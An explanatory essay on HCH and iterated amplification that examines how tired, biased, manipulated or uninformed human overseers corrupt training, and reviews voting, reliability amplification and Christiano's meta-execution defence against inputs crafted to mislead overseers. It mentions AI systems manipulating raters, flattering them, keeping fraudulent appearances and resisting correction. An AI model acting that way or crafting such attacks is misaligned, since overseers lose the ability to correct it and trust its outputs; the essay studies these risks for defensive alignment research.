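# Real and idealised human overseers in HCH-style amplification, and how to detect compromised human input

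## HCH, amplification and the human they copy

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a theoretical model of good judgement from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. In the model, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano devised it to define precisely what someone would conclude after far more thought than one person can manage. Several proposals for training advanced AI aim to approximate HCH because they need human judgement on tasks that no single human can judge, such as economic policy or the security of a large computer network.

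Nobody can build HCH, since it needs endlessly many copies of one person. Developers can only collect answers and ratings from real people, who get tired, hold prejudices, fall for tricks and lack facts. The real overseer is the person who gives these answers and ratings. The idealised overseer is the same person if they were informed, rested and free of manipulation, and had enough time to reflect. Compromised input is any answer or rating that differs from what the idealised overseer would give, whatever the cause.

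### One question on a three-level tree

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a person called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The Hugh it imitates therefore has a machine too, which imitates another Hugh with a machine, and so on without end.

This looks circular, and a reader of the post, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the recursion ever stops. It doesn't stop if Hugh merely passes each question on, because an infinite tower of Hughs then relays the question and no one works on it. Another reader, Vaniver, gave a policy that does stop. Hugh answers the questions he can, splits any that are too complicated into subquestions, and puts each subquestion to the machine separately.

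Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, contains a question that splits well into smaller ones: how long will a flight take? Hugh, at the top level, doesn't know, but he sees that the answer depends on the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination, so he asks the machine about each. Three copies of Hugh on the second level receive these questions. One looks up the forecast and reports a headwind. Another finds that the airport is busy and reports a likely wait of twenty minutes. The copy asked about the crew cannot judge it as a whole, so he asks about each member. On the third level, one copy reads the captain's record, another reads the first officer's, and both answer without consulting anyone. The copy who asked combines their reports into a verdict on the crew. The Hugh at the top uses that verdict, the headwind and the wait to write down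 a flight time.

The branching structure is a question tree, and no copy needs to see all of it. The copy who reads the captain's record may not know that anyone wants a flight time. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass some of this information down, such as the chain of questions so far, so that a copy can notice a loop where A depends on B, B on C and C on A. A copy can also report that it made no progress.

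In the basic version, each copy answers once and is gone. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a stronger version, "strong HCH", which allows conversation: the asker gets a pointer to a copy, can send that copy follow-up messages, and can pass the pointer to someone else in a message.

How much such a tree could accomplish is an open question. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from the set of questions a person can answer in fifteen minutes with a computer, which excludes, for example, anything in a branch of physics the person has never heard of. The project explores whether many small contributions, from people who mostly don't know the big picture, can add up to answers outside that set. A reader called cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. A tree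 of that size holds about 1.1 billion copies, who together do some three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that the hardest problem was roughly the step from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

### The loop that approximates HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training procedure. It needs a person H and a model X that should learn to answer questions. Amplification makes H a more capable overseer by letting H split a question and use several copies of X as assistants; the notation for the whole team is Amplify^H(X). Distillation trains X to reproduce the team's answers at lower cost. One round runs as follows:

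1. The procedure draws a question Q from some broad set.
2. H writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X supplies an answer A₁. They repeat this k times, where k is fixed in advance.
3. H reads the subanswers and writes a final answer A.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it can later produce such an answer alone.

The transcript of a round is the list (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). To save H's time, a second model, the human predictor, learns from the transcripts to stand in for H.

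At the start, X answers at random and the team is no better than H alone. X then learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. Once it can, H uses X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. H splits each question only once per round, and the tree gets deeper because X answers the subquestions using what it learned in earlier rounds. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, though its internal workings need not resemble a tree.

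*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) identifies HCH as the fixed point of a training process. Let Amp(M) be the answers of a human who has access to a model M. Repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M) pushes it toward the point where M = Amp(M) and another round of training would change nothing. Training would reach this fixed point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

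Christiano defined weaker variants of HCH that someone could actually run. With a prediction algorithm P, the system HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P only has to predict a person who has the current system at hand, and developers can record such a person. To predict HCH itself, P would have to guess the output of an infinite tree that no one has observed. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build. In max-HCHᴬ, a version for reinforcement learning, an algorithm A that learns from rewards produces the output it expects to be rated highest by a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. A third variant replaces P with the forecasts of a market.

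None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably match the learner's full ability, but that the other two probably could not match the predictor or market inside them. He was also unsure whether the systems would keep reflecting the person's judgement. A more guarded Hugh, who refuses to act on answers he cannot check, gives a less capable system that is more likely to serve his interests. The hope that a system can both be capable and serve the human's interests depends on the human being "suitably prudent and wise", which a real overseer may not always be.

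### What every copy inherits

These schemes get their information about real people from demonstrations and ratings. The demonstrations are the transcripts, which show which subquestions H thought worth asking and how H combined the subanswers. Ratings are used where a model learns from reward, as in max-HCHᴬ. The most common kind is the preference label, which records which of two AI outputs a person said was better. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that people find it somewhat easier and faster to compare outputs than to produce good ones.

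Either kind of record also unintentionally captures the state the person was in at the time. In the Arbital essay, Christiano holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so that each act of judgement is "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with a different question and different replies from the machine. If Hugh slept badly before those two days, every copy slept badly. If someone had just told him a lie about the airline, the copy who reads the captain's record believes it, and so does the copy who weighs that report.

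A trained system probably reduces this a little. The same essay describes a practical scheme in which the system asks the person for help on a random 1% of questions and predicts their answer on the other 99%. The records therefore come from many different days, and the predictor learns some blend of the good and bad days. Blending doesn't remove flaws that stay constant from day to day, such as a lifelong prejudice or a gap in the person's knowledge.

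Christiano and colleagues also point out that no external measure of a good answer exists for the tasks they have in mind. The standard is implicit in how H combines subanswers, a step that usually mixes facts with value judgements. A developer therefore can't find compromised input by comparing H's answers with the right ones. Hubinger concludes that the alignment of HCH, the ideal itself, is likely to depend heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow.

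### Two meanings of "idealised"

An "idealised human" may mean a person in better conditions (rested, well informed, and safe from threats and pressure) or a person who has reflected for longer. The two meanings are easy to confuse. HCH provides a kind of reflection that is divided among many short-lived copies. It does not improve Hugh's conditions, which depend on whoever chooses him and looks after him.

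Christiano offered HCH as the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems. In the Arbital essay, J is a machine that answers any question, and R[J] is the set of answers a person gives after a few days of work with J at hand. J captures the person's considered judgement when J = R[J], meaning that further reflection changes none of the answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may answer partly at random. The condition J = R[J] is the same equation as M = Amp(M), and it does not require the person to be well rested or well informed.

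In the essay, Christiano raises an objection to his own definition that shows why this matters. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be hardly better than the child's knee-jerk reaction, because a four-year-old doesn't think to ask "How should I approach this question?" An adult with a few seconds per question, instead of a few days, would do badly too. Christiano thought there was a good chance that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, beyond which reflection can make up for the thinker's own shortcomings. His favourable example is chess, where an adult with the machine can ask about the position after every possible move, and about every position after that, and should end up playing perfectly, while the child would still play terribly. Extra reflection can't replace better conditions for someone below the threshold, and nobody has shown where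 it lies for messier questions or whether an exhausted or frightened adult is above it.

Shah and colleagues combine the two meanings. Their goal for amplified oversight, a family of methods that includes amplification, is feedback as good as a human could give who understood all the reasons behind the AI's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Understanding the reasons is one of the conditions a human needs, but the definition leaves out others, such as rest and freedom from pressure. This raises the threshold question again, of whether a person with unlimited reflection would notice being tired or under pressure and allow for it.

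*Epistemology of HCH* compares HCH with a fuller ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew their own mind well enough to catch its biases. This ideal covers more of what "idealised" should cover, but it doesn't indicate how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH has a structure that developers can try to approximate. The essay also points out that no one can compare HCH with a sample of enlightened judgements, because such judgements don't occur naturally. Anyone who wants to measure how far a real overseer falls short of the ideal faces the same difficulty.

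### How real answers go wrong

Fatigue is the simplest cause. Shah and colleagues describe raters who lack the energy or motivation to examine an answer's content and fall back on the rule that longer is better. A reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, can pick up that rule and then reward the AI trained against it for length. Bias, unlike fatigue, persists when raters are rested. Their example is egocentric bias, the tendency to favour whatever matches one's own beliefs, which may teach AI systems to flatter.

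Manipulation means that a person or system steers the overseer's judgement. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI rewarded for user-reported satisfaction, which may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. An overseer who lacks context can be alert, fair and free of influence, and still be wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. Someone who has read only the first fifty pages might approve it in good faith.

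These causes call for different remedies. Rest helps with fatigue. For the contract, Shah and colleagues propose a second AI that points to a flaw in a few lines, which a person can judge quickly. For bias, they suggest avoiding situations where it is extreme, or modelling the bias and using the model to infer, from the biased answer, the one the person would endorse. Splitting a question into easier ones does not by itself remove bias because, as they concede, people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. Relying on the person to notice manipulation seems to me a mistake, because successful manipulation leaves them satisfied with their answer.

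Errors from any cause can be independent or shared, and whether more copies help depends on which they are. An independent error is one that a copy makes by chance and that others are unlikely to repeat. Suppose every copy has a 1% chance of such an error, and one error anywhere spoils the final answer. A tree of 100 copies then fails about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If three copies instead answer each question and the majority wins, a wrong majority requires at least two errors, which happens with probability 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.03%. The tree then fails about 3% of the time.

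A shared error is a mistake that all copies make on the same question, so voting cannot correct it. When each copy is only somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes an error more likely. If each copy independently errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs about 65% of the time.

Taken literally, HCH has hardly any independent errors, because copies of Hugh in the same state will do the same thing when asked the same question in the same words. Their answers can differ only if something outside them changes, such as the wording of the question, the day Hugh was recorded, or the person being copied. Slips from tiredness are therefore independent if the three answers come from three different days, but shared if they all come from the same bad day. Bias tends to be shared in either case, and so does missing context, unless some copy can find the missing fact. The Arbital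 essay's example is the exact weight of Mars, which judgement alone can't produce if nobody in the tree has the data or a way to collect it.

### More than one HCH

The most extreme shared error is one that the copies pass to each other. HCH is the solution of an equation, which may have more than one. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it described a solution in which HCH replies to every question with the same "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into writing it out. Hugh consults the machine, reads the text and writes it down as his own answer. The machine has then imitated Hugh perfectly, and the definition of HCH holds at every point in the tree. A milder case in the same comment is an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof is impossible to communicate.

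Christiano agreed that if the queries are not well-founded, specifying Hugh does not specify HCH, and there is a class of solutions. He said that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method to find the good one without that work.

"Well-founded" means that every chain of questions ends at one that Hugh answers without help, as in the flight question. Hugh alone determines the answers of the copies at the bottom, their answers determine those of the copies above them, and so on to the top, so only one result is possible (setting chance aside). If the questions form a circle, more than one result may be possible. In the Arbital essay's example, someone explores the possible continuations of a chess game without realising that play can return to an earlier position. The value of that position then depends on itself, and the machine can rate it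 a win or a loss without contradiction when the correct verdict is a draw.

The essay had considered something close to the universal answer, which it called "virus V", and gives reasons to think the pure form is unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions directly, and he probably wouldn't reply to those with a complicated virus. It is also unclear whether any text has that much power over him. But harmful effects could spread through related questions without copying themselves exactly, and some ways of using the machine make this more likely. For example, if Hugh has found a decent plan for getting to the moon, he could ask the machine for the best plan, which is the same question he was asked, and adopt the reply if it looks better than his own. Once found, the best plan would persist as a fixed point, but so would a bad plan that is more persuasive than any good one. Christiano called this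 approach dangerous.

Christiano's main defence is scrutiny. Before reading an answer, Hugh can ask whether reading it would lead him into a mistake, and he can repeat important checks in different ways. This works if each round of correction removes more errors than it adds, which depends on how reliable Hugh was to begin with. If scrutiny fails, Christiano would allow only well-founded questions. Limiting what each copy may read, which he proposed elsewhere, is another defence. Checking whether the copies agree would not help, because in a bad fixed point they agree completely.

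Even the fallback is weaker in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that if people always split questions into strictly smaller ones, the limit of the process should in theory have a single fixed point. But training reaches only a finite depth, and people may not always manage a strict split. Several fixed points could then be possible, and which one training reaches seems to depend on how the early predictors make their predictions. If they make whichever predictions lead to an easily predictable world, for example, the outcome could be highly unsafe, even if Hugh was rested, fair and well informed whenever he was recorded.

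## The 2018 experiments with a learned stand-in for the human

In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 amplification experiments, a short program stood in for the human H, and a neural network learned to imitate the program. The networks were tiny by today's standards and the tasks were puzzles, but the setup had the working parts of an amplification scheme. Because its overseer never made a mistake, it is easier to see where a real person's mistakes would enter.

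### The training loop

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H and the model X answer questions together, which produces the transcripts.
2. The human predictor, written H′, trains on those transcripts. Given a question and the subanswers so far, it learns to produce H's next subquestion or final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and works through many new questions with X. The system keeps each question together with the answer that H′ and X reached.
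4. X trains on these pairs.

X therefore never learns from H directly. This saves H's time, because H′ only has to learn how H splits questions and combines subanswers, which takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task.

H has to supply new transcripts throughout training, because H′ must predict how H reacts to subanswers from X, and X keeps changing. At first, X's subanswers are close to random. In the experiments, H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so an H′ trained only on early transcripts would mostly have learned to write question marks. Later, X's subanswers are usually right and H has to combine them, so H′ needs later transcripts to learn how to do this.

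If H were a real person, a developer might also use these new transcripts to detect a change in that person. If H′ suddenly became worse at predicting H, either X would have started giving a new kind of subanswer or H would have started deciding differently, perhaps from tiredness. The developer couldn't tell which from the drop alone. Showing H an old question with its old subanswers would help, because X's part is then fixed and a different decision must come from H. The 2018 experiments didn't need this test because H was a program, which doesn't get tired.

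### Five puzzles with a program as overseer

In each task, X received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. H never saw the whole set. It could ask for individual facts, which the system always supplied correctly, and it sent all other subquestions to X.

One task used a permutation, a rule σ that sends each of up to 64 items to another. Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 13 applications of the rule. H asks X where x is after 6 applications and gets y. It then asks where y is after 6 more and gets z. Finally it looks up σ(z), a single fact, and gives that as the answer. The other tasks split in a similar way:

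| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k applications of the rule? | Ask about half the applications, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, if x is defined from y and z? | Ask for y and z, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
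| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Ask for the first step, then the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0 and with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The shortest-path program used the trick from the moon-plan example, which Christiano had called dangerous for a human. To find the path from s to t, H asked X for the first step, compared the reply with an alternative (a random neighbour of s or a second reply from X), and kept whichever was closer to t. In the puzzle, H could check that each proposed step was a neighbour of s, and it compared the steps by distance, so persuasion could not affect the choice.

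X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed only the thousands of calls to H shown in the table, rather than the tens of millions of correct examples the comparison network needed. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, and perhaps a high-quality language model as H′.

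Even with a perfect H, small errors built up. X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. On permutations, the team was also slightly less accurate at each level of the tree than X was at the level below, because the team needed several subanswers to all be correct.

The experiments provide very little evidence about human overseers. They used no information about real humans, and H was already the ideal, so by design there was no gap between the real and the idealised overseer. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't bear on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy way they would do it.

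### What H′ copies from a flawed overseer

The 2018 paper sketches a more realistic task in which H chooses between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. H must then weigh the answers and decide, for example, which risks are acceptable.

If H never thinks to ask how each design serves people who can't climb stairs, H′ will learn to leave out that subquestion, and X will learn to compare designs without considering those people. If H asks but gives the answer too little weight, H′ will learn that weighting. H′ will also learn how readily H believes a subanswer. If H accepts any confident cost estimate, H′ will too, on far more questions than H ever sees.

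A developer can measure how often H′ makes the same decision as H. A high score shows that H′ copies H faithfully, but it is no evidence that H's decisions were sound. H′ can even score higher when H makes consistent errors than when H makes random ones. If H slips at random on 5% of decisions, no predictor can match much more than 95% of them. But a predictor can match H perfectly even if H has a fixed prejudice or forgets the same subquestion every time.

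The measure of X's progress had the same limitation. The puzzles got harder whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data, and those answers came from H′ and X. If H had been consistently wrong, X could have passed this test just as easily. The 2018 experiments could detect wrong answers only because a program could compute the right ones, which is impossible for the tasks amplification is meant for.

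Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, is one way to try to separate what H wants from H's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues object that it would need a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer without their cognitive limits. No data could show that such a model was right, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences. Amplification doesn't need a model of human error, but without one it can't remove the errors it copies.

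### Möhn's study of a failing overseer

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to test what happens when the overseer in this setup sometimes fails. The question is number 23 in his list *Twenty-three AI alignment research project definitions*. He wanted to know when amplification raises the failure rate and when it lowers the rate if X learns by reinforcement learning. The answer would help show whether developers always need reliability amplification, an extra step that makes a team of copies fail less often than a single copy.

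Reinforcement learning might make the extra step unnecessary. A model trained by imitation may copy a bad answer, whereas one trained by reinforcement learning learns only from the overseer's ratings of its own answers. If the overseer misjudges at random 1% of the time, the average reward for an answer changes by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a terrible answer still gets a low average reward. This protection disappears if the overseer misjudges the same kind of answer every time.

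In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Möhn planned to convert the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, introduce overseer failures and measure the overall failure rate. He later changed the order and began with the original, supervised version, using a tiny model on easy tasks to find mistakes quickly.

In Möhn's one encouraging result, X, or more exactly a running average of its recent versions, learned to be more reliable than the team training it. The 2018 experiments also used such an average to keep training stable, but in them X always lagged behind its team. A likely explanation for the difference is that a network can't predict scattered failures, so it learns to give the most common answer, which is usually right. Möhn says his other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes.

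Christiano paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn writes in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) that his results were not obviously good enough to get more funding from Christiano, and that two other funds turned him down. The reinforcement-learning experiments seem never to have been run. One result from a tiny supervised model does not answer his question, and it gives no reason to expect X to correct a mistake that H makes consistently.

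### Voting at every call

The simplest form of reliability amplification is the majority vote from the earlier example, which cut the failure rate of a 100-call tree from about 63% to about 3%.

However, 3% is still higher than the 1% error rate of a single call, and amplification repeats. If X learns to answer like the whole tree, errors included, and then serves as the assistant in the next round, each call fails 3% of the time. Even with voting, the next tree fails about 22% of the time, and the one after that fails almost always.

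Voting offsets the errors that accumulate across calls only if the starting error rate ε is low enough. A majority of three fails with probability about 3ε², so a tree of 100 such votes fails with probability about 300ε². This is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300, or about 0.33%. Each round makes the system more reliable below that threshold and less reliable above it. More votes raise the threshold. With five votes per call and a 1% error rate, the tree fails about 0.1% of the time, so the error rate falls tenfold.

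These calculations assume that sound copies give the same answer, which they often won't on open questions. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, voting can't push the error rate below 1% unless the copies can recognise each other's good answers. Christiano's version of the scheme therefore lets three copies talk before each proposes an answer. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. This works if sound copies are better than chance at recognising good proposals. It uses some of their thinking time, and it can fail if the faulty copy is much cleverer than the other two and can mislead them.

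Voting can be very effective when each step has a single right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their system solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It gave each move to a separate call of a language model and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw away badly formatted replies, because a formatting error may be a sign of faulty reasoning.

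Their formula shows why a small lead is enough. If a correct answer with probability p competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead. For p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a million moves, so the whole puzzle would succeed only about a third of the time. With k = 4, it would succeed about 99% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues also started with a task already divided into steps. In amplification, H has to choose how to divide the question, and voting on the steps does not fix a bad division.

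### When most copies are wrong

The Hanoi result also depends on the right answer being at least as likely as any wrong one. When a wrong answer is more likely, voting increases the error rate, and adding more votes increases it further. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority vote among 11 copies is wrong about 75% of the time, and one among 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

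Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, proved that as votes are added from repeated samples of one model, the chance of failure on a question falls towards zero if the right answer is the model's most common one, and rises towards certainty if it isn't. They tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time. When the copies answered directly, voting was barely more accurate than a single copy, because the right answer was often present but in the minority.

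Averaging numerical estimates didn't help much either. On rough estimation problems, errors shared by all copies of a model made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

Even when most copies are right, shared errors reduce the value of each extra vote. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N copies are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6. At that correlation, no number of copies is worth more than about 3.3. Giving each copy a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, failed to fix this in the paper's tests on competition mathematics.

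Combining different models does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. AI judges, whose work is closer to an overseer's, show a similar pattern. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three scored only 0.06% above the best single judge.

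All of this evidence concerns language models, and people may share fewer mistakes. But H′ is a model too, and asking it three times gives three votes that all depend on the same transcripts. If the transcripts contain H's prejudice, all three votes are likely to contain it too. An attack that fools every copy would also affect all three votes. Christiano proposed a different defence against such attacks, an overseer who sees only small questions.

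### What later work uses instead

Newer methods have kept parts of the 2018 setup but replaced the program that played H. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still splits questions. It trains one model to write subquestions, using only problems with known answers, and then trains a second model to solve the problems without the subquestions. The known answers can reveal an unhelpful split, a safeguard that amplification lacks, but they also restrict the method to problems that someone can already check.

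Weak-to-strong training still uses an imperfect teacher. A strong model learns only from the judgements of a weaker one, which stands in for a human supervising a more capable AI. Researchers can choose tasks whose answers they know and measure how many of the teacher's mistakes the student copies, which is close to what Möhn wanted to find out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on improving this training, and the agents did better than human researchers.

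*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines oversight in stages, where each overseer supervises a stronger system that then helps supervise the next. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to score about 10 points out of 11. The success rate falls further as the gap grows.

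Real people were the overseers again in later work such as Anthropic's *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models*, where a language model helped them with difficult tasks.

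## Christiano's overseer who sees only small questions

Voting can't protect a question tree from an input that would mislead every copy. Christiano calls such an input an attack, which he defines as a sequence of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, for example by convincing them to lie or sabotage the project.

Security amplification combines copies of an overseer that an attack can mislead into a group that is harder to mislead than any one copy. Christiano proposes cutting every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack and showing each copy only a few of them. The scheme's only information about real people is one person's answers to small questions. The idealised overseer is the same person without the weak spots, who would stay cooperative whatever they read.

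The argument relies on some measure of complexity. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and let k⁰ be the level below which nobody can split a question further. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, and the copies can split everything above k⁰ into simpler pieces, then no copy has to read anything as complex as an attack. An attack on the group must therefore be more complex than an attack on one person. Christiano would then repeat the step, building groups out of groups, with a round of distillation in between to limit the computation needed. He wants each round to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack, because adding a fixed amount each time would take too many rounds.

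### Reading a message that no copy sees whole

In ordinary HCH, Hugh reads the whole question before he splits it, so an attack in the question reaches him at once. To address this, Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which a copy of Hugh works with pointers to the input instead of the input. The first copy sees only something like "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where [red] and [blue] stand for text it hasn't opened. It can open a pointer, ask another copy about it, or reply. When it opens a pointer, it usually finds a short message with more pointers.

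Christiano sketched how a group could work out the meaning of a sentence this way. One copy holds a pointer to the list of words and considers every place to cut the list in two. For each cut, it asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of the two parts, and asks which pairs of meanings fit together. A copy that receives a long part cuts it again. Only the copies at the bottom read any of the original text, and each reads only a small piece. The rest work with descriptions of meaning that other copies wrote.

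An attacker can choose the original text but not those descriptions, which the copies write. The copies try to avoid wording that could cause trouble for whoever reads it next. Christiano hopes this second influence would make a successful attack much harder.

### How simple is a question?

Christiano measures complexity by how rarely a question would come up, rather than by its length. Imagine that a well-meaning person picks a question at random. They might type random letters or think of an event in their life. Half of the time, they pick a random question and then take one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. µ(Q) is the probability that they end up with the question Q, and the complexity of Q is

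k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit makes a question half as likely.

A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it is more likely to come up. Suppose that answering a question takes N subquestions, and that Q′ could be a subquestion of several parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The random picker reaches Q′ through the parent Qᵢ with probability ½ × µ(Qᵢ) × 1/N, because half of the draws are subquestions and Q′ is one of N. Adding up the parents, and allowing for the chance of picking Q′ in some other way, gives

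µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Q′ is therefore simpler than its actual parent Q as long as µ(Q) is at most 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 subquestions, that fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Someone who sees only the subquestion should have no more than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from.

Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?" It could come from a question about whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many others. If 100 equally likely questions lead to it, the subquestion is at least three times as likely as any one of them, which makes it about 1.6 bits simpler. But if a copy asks "Is this argument convincing?" and pastes in the whole argument, the subquestion reveals the parent question and may be no simpler than its parent.

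Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected a better one to replace it. Even a better one would deal with only some kinds of compromised input. The scheme assumes that common questions are safe and that rare ones may not be. That assumption fits manipulation, which often depends on carefully chosen words, but not ordinary prejudice, which shows up on common questions too. A copy can give a biased answer to "Is this applicant reliable?" while trying its best to help, so the question wouldn't count as an attack.

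### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano applied the idea to three hypothetical weaknesses. In one, Hugh fails whenever he reads the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of them while guessing how "not playing so…" will end. Under meta-execution, different copies of Hugh read "not", "playing" and "solitaire". Other copies work with a structure such as "the assertion that [x] has property [y]", so the group can understand the sentence even though no copy has read the three words together.

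Christiano assumes that the copies don't know which phrase is dangerous, because the method should also work against an attacker who knows Hugh's weaknesses better than anyone on his side does. The copies can vary their wording at random, so the attacker has to engineer a situation in which they are likely to write the phrase themselves. If the phrase still turns up occasionally, those errors are independent and voting can correct them. The method doesn't help if the phrase is as common as "one more".

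An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to defuse, because somebody eventually has to judge it. The group can judge it in steps, with copies checking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and another copy reviewing the list of steps and asking whether someone who reasoned that way should have been convinced. If one step misled a copy, the group can split that step further. But an argument might convince Hugh, convince him again when he reviews how it did so, and again when he reviews that review. Further splitting would not make such an argument harder to find.

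Christiano wasn't sure that accepting such an argument would be a mistake, since Hugh would endorse his own reasons at every level. This reasoning uses Hugh's approval to test whether he has gone wrong. The "universal answer" would also pass that test, because every copy of Hugh that reads it agrees with it.

Some judgements can't be broken into smaller steps. A person may answer a short question instantly without knowing where the answer came from. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. The group can still ask about many variations of the case, look for reasons to distrust intuition there, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several. Asking about variations would reveal a reaction that depends on the wording, but not a prejudice that stays the same in all of them.

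Christiano published these examples in 2016 and admitted that he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would fix any of them. He suggested testing it with people by picking a simple idea and seeing whether human copies can make decisions without encountering it, even when someone designs the inputs to force it on them. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work.

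Christiano describes elsewhere how a group can go wrong while every member behaves well. Suppose a copy asks "What does the user want?", receives a list of values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that list. Both questions look innocent, but the group is now pursuing a rough guess at the user's values as if it were exact, and it may resist correction. Christiano would rather have the copy ask what to do given that the list is only a best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. Keeping the questions small doesn't prevent this failure, so the overseer has to know beforehand which ways of splitting a question are dangerous.

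### The 100-million-question test

The scheme depends on the smallest pieces being safe. Christiano proposed to check this by having people write questions and look for any that make the overseer misbehave. At one question every 30 seconds, a full-time worker produces about 200,000 a year, and ten workers produce two million. Christiano guessed that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing would. A year's work by ten people would then equal between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, so a search equivalent to 100 million seemed easy to him. He would be surprised if it found an attack on a careful overseer. If it did, he expected that training could make the overseer more resistant to it.

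Suppose the search finds no attacks. If a random question is an attack with probability p, then n independent draws contain no attack with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100 million, this probability is 5% when p is about 3 in 100 million. We can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 100 million questions are attacks.

This result is strong for a single question but weaker for a large tree. The tree of 1.1 billion copies that cousin_it asked about could still contain about 33 attacks if its questions resembled random ones and the true attack rate was at the limit.

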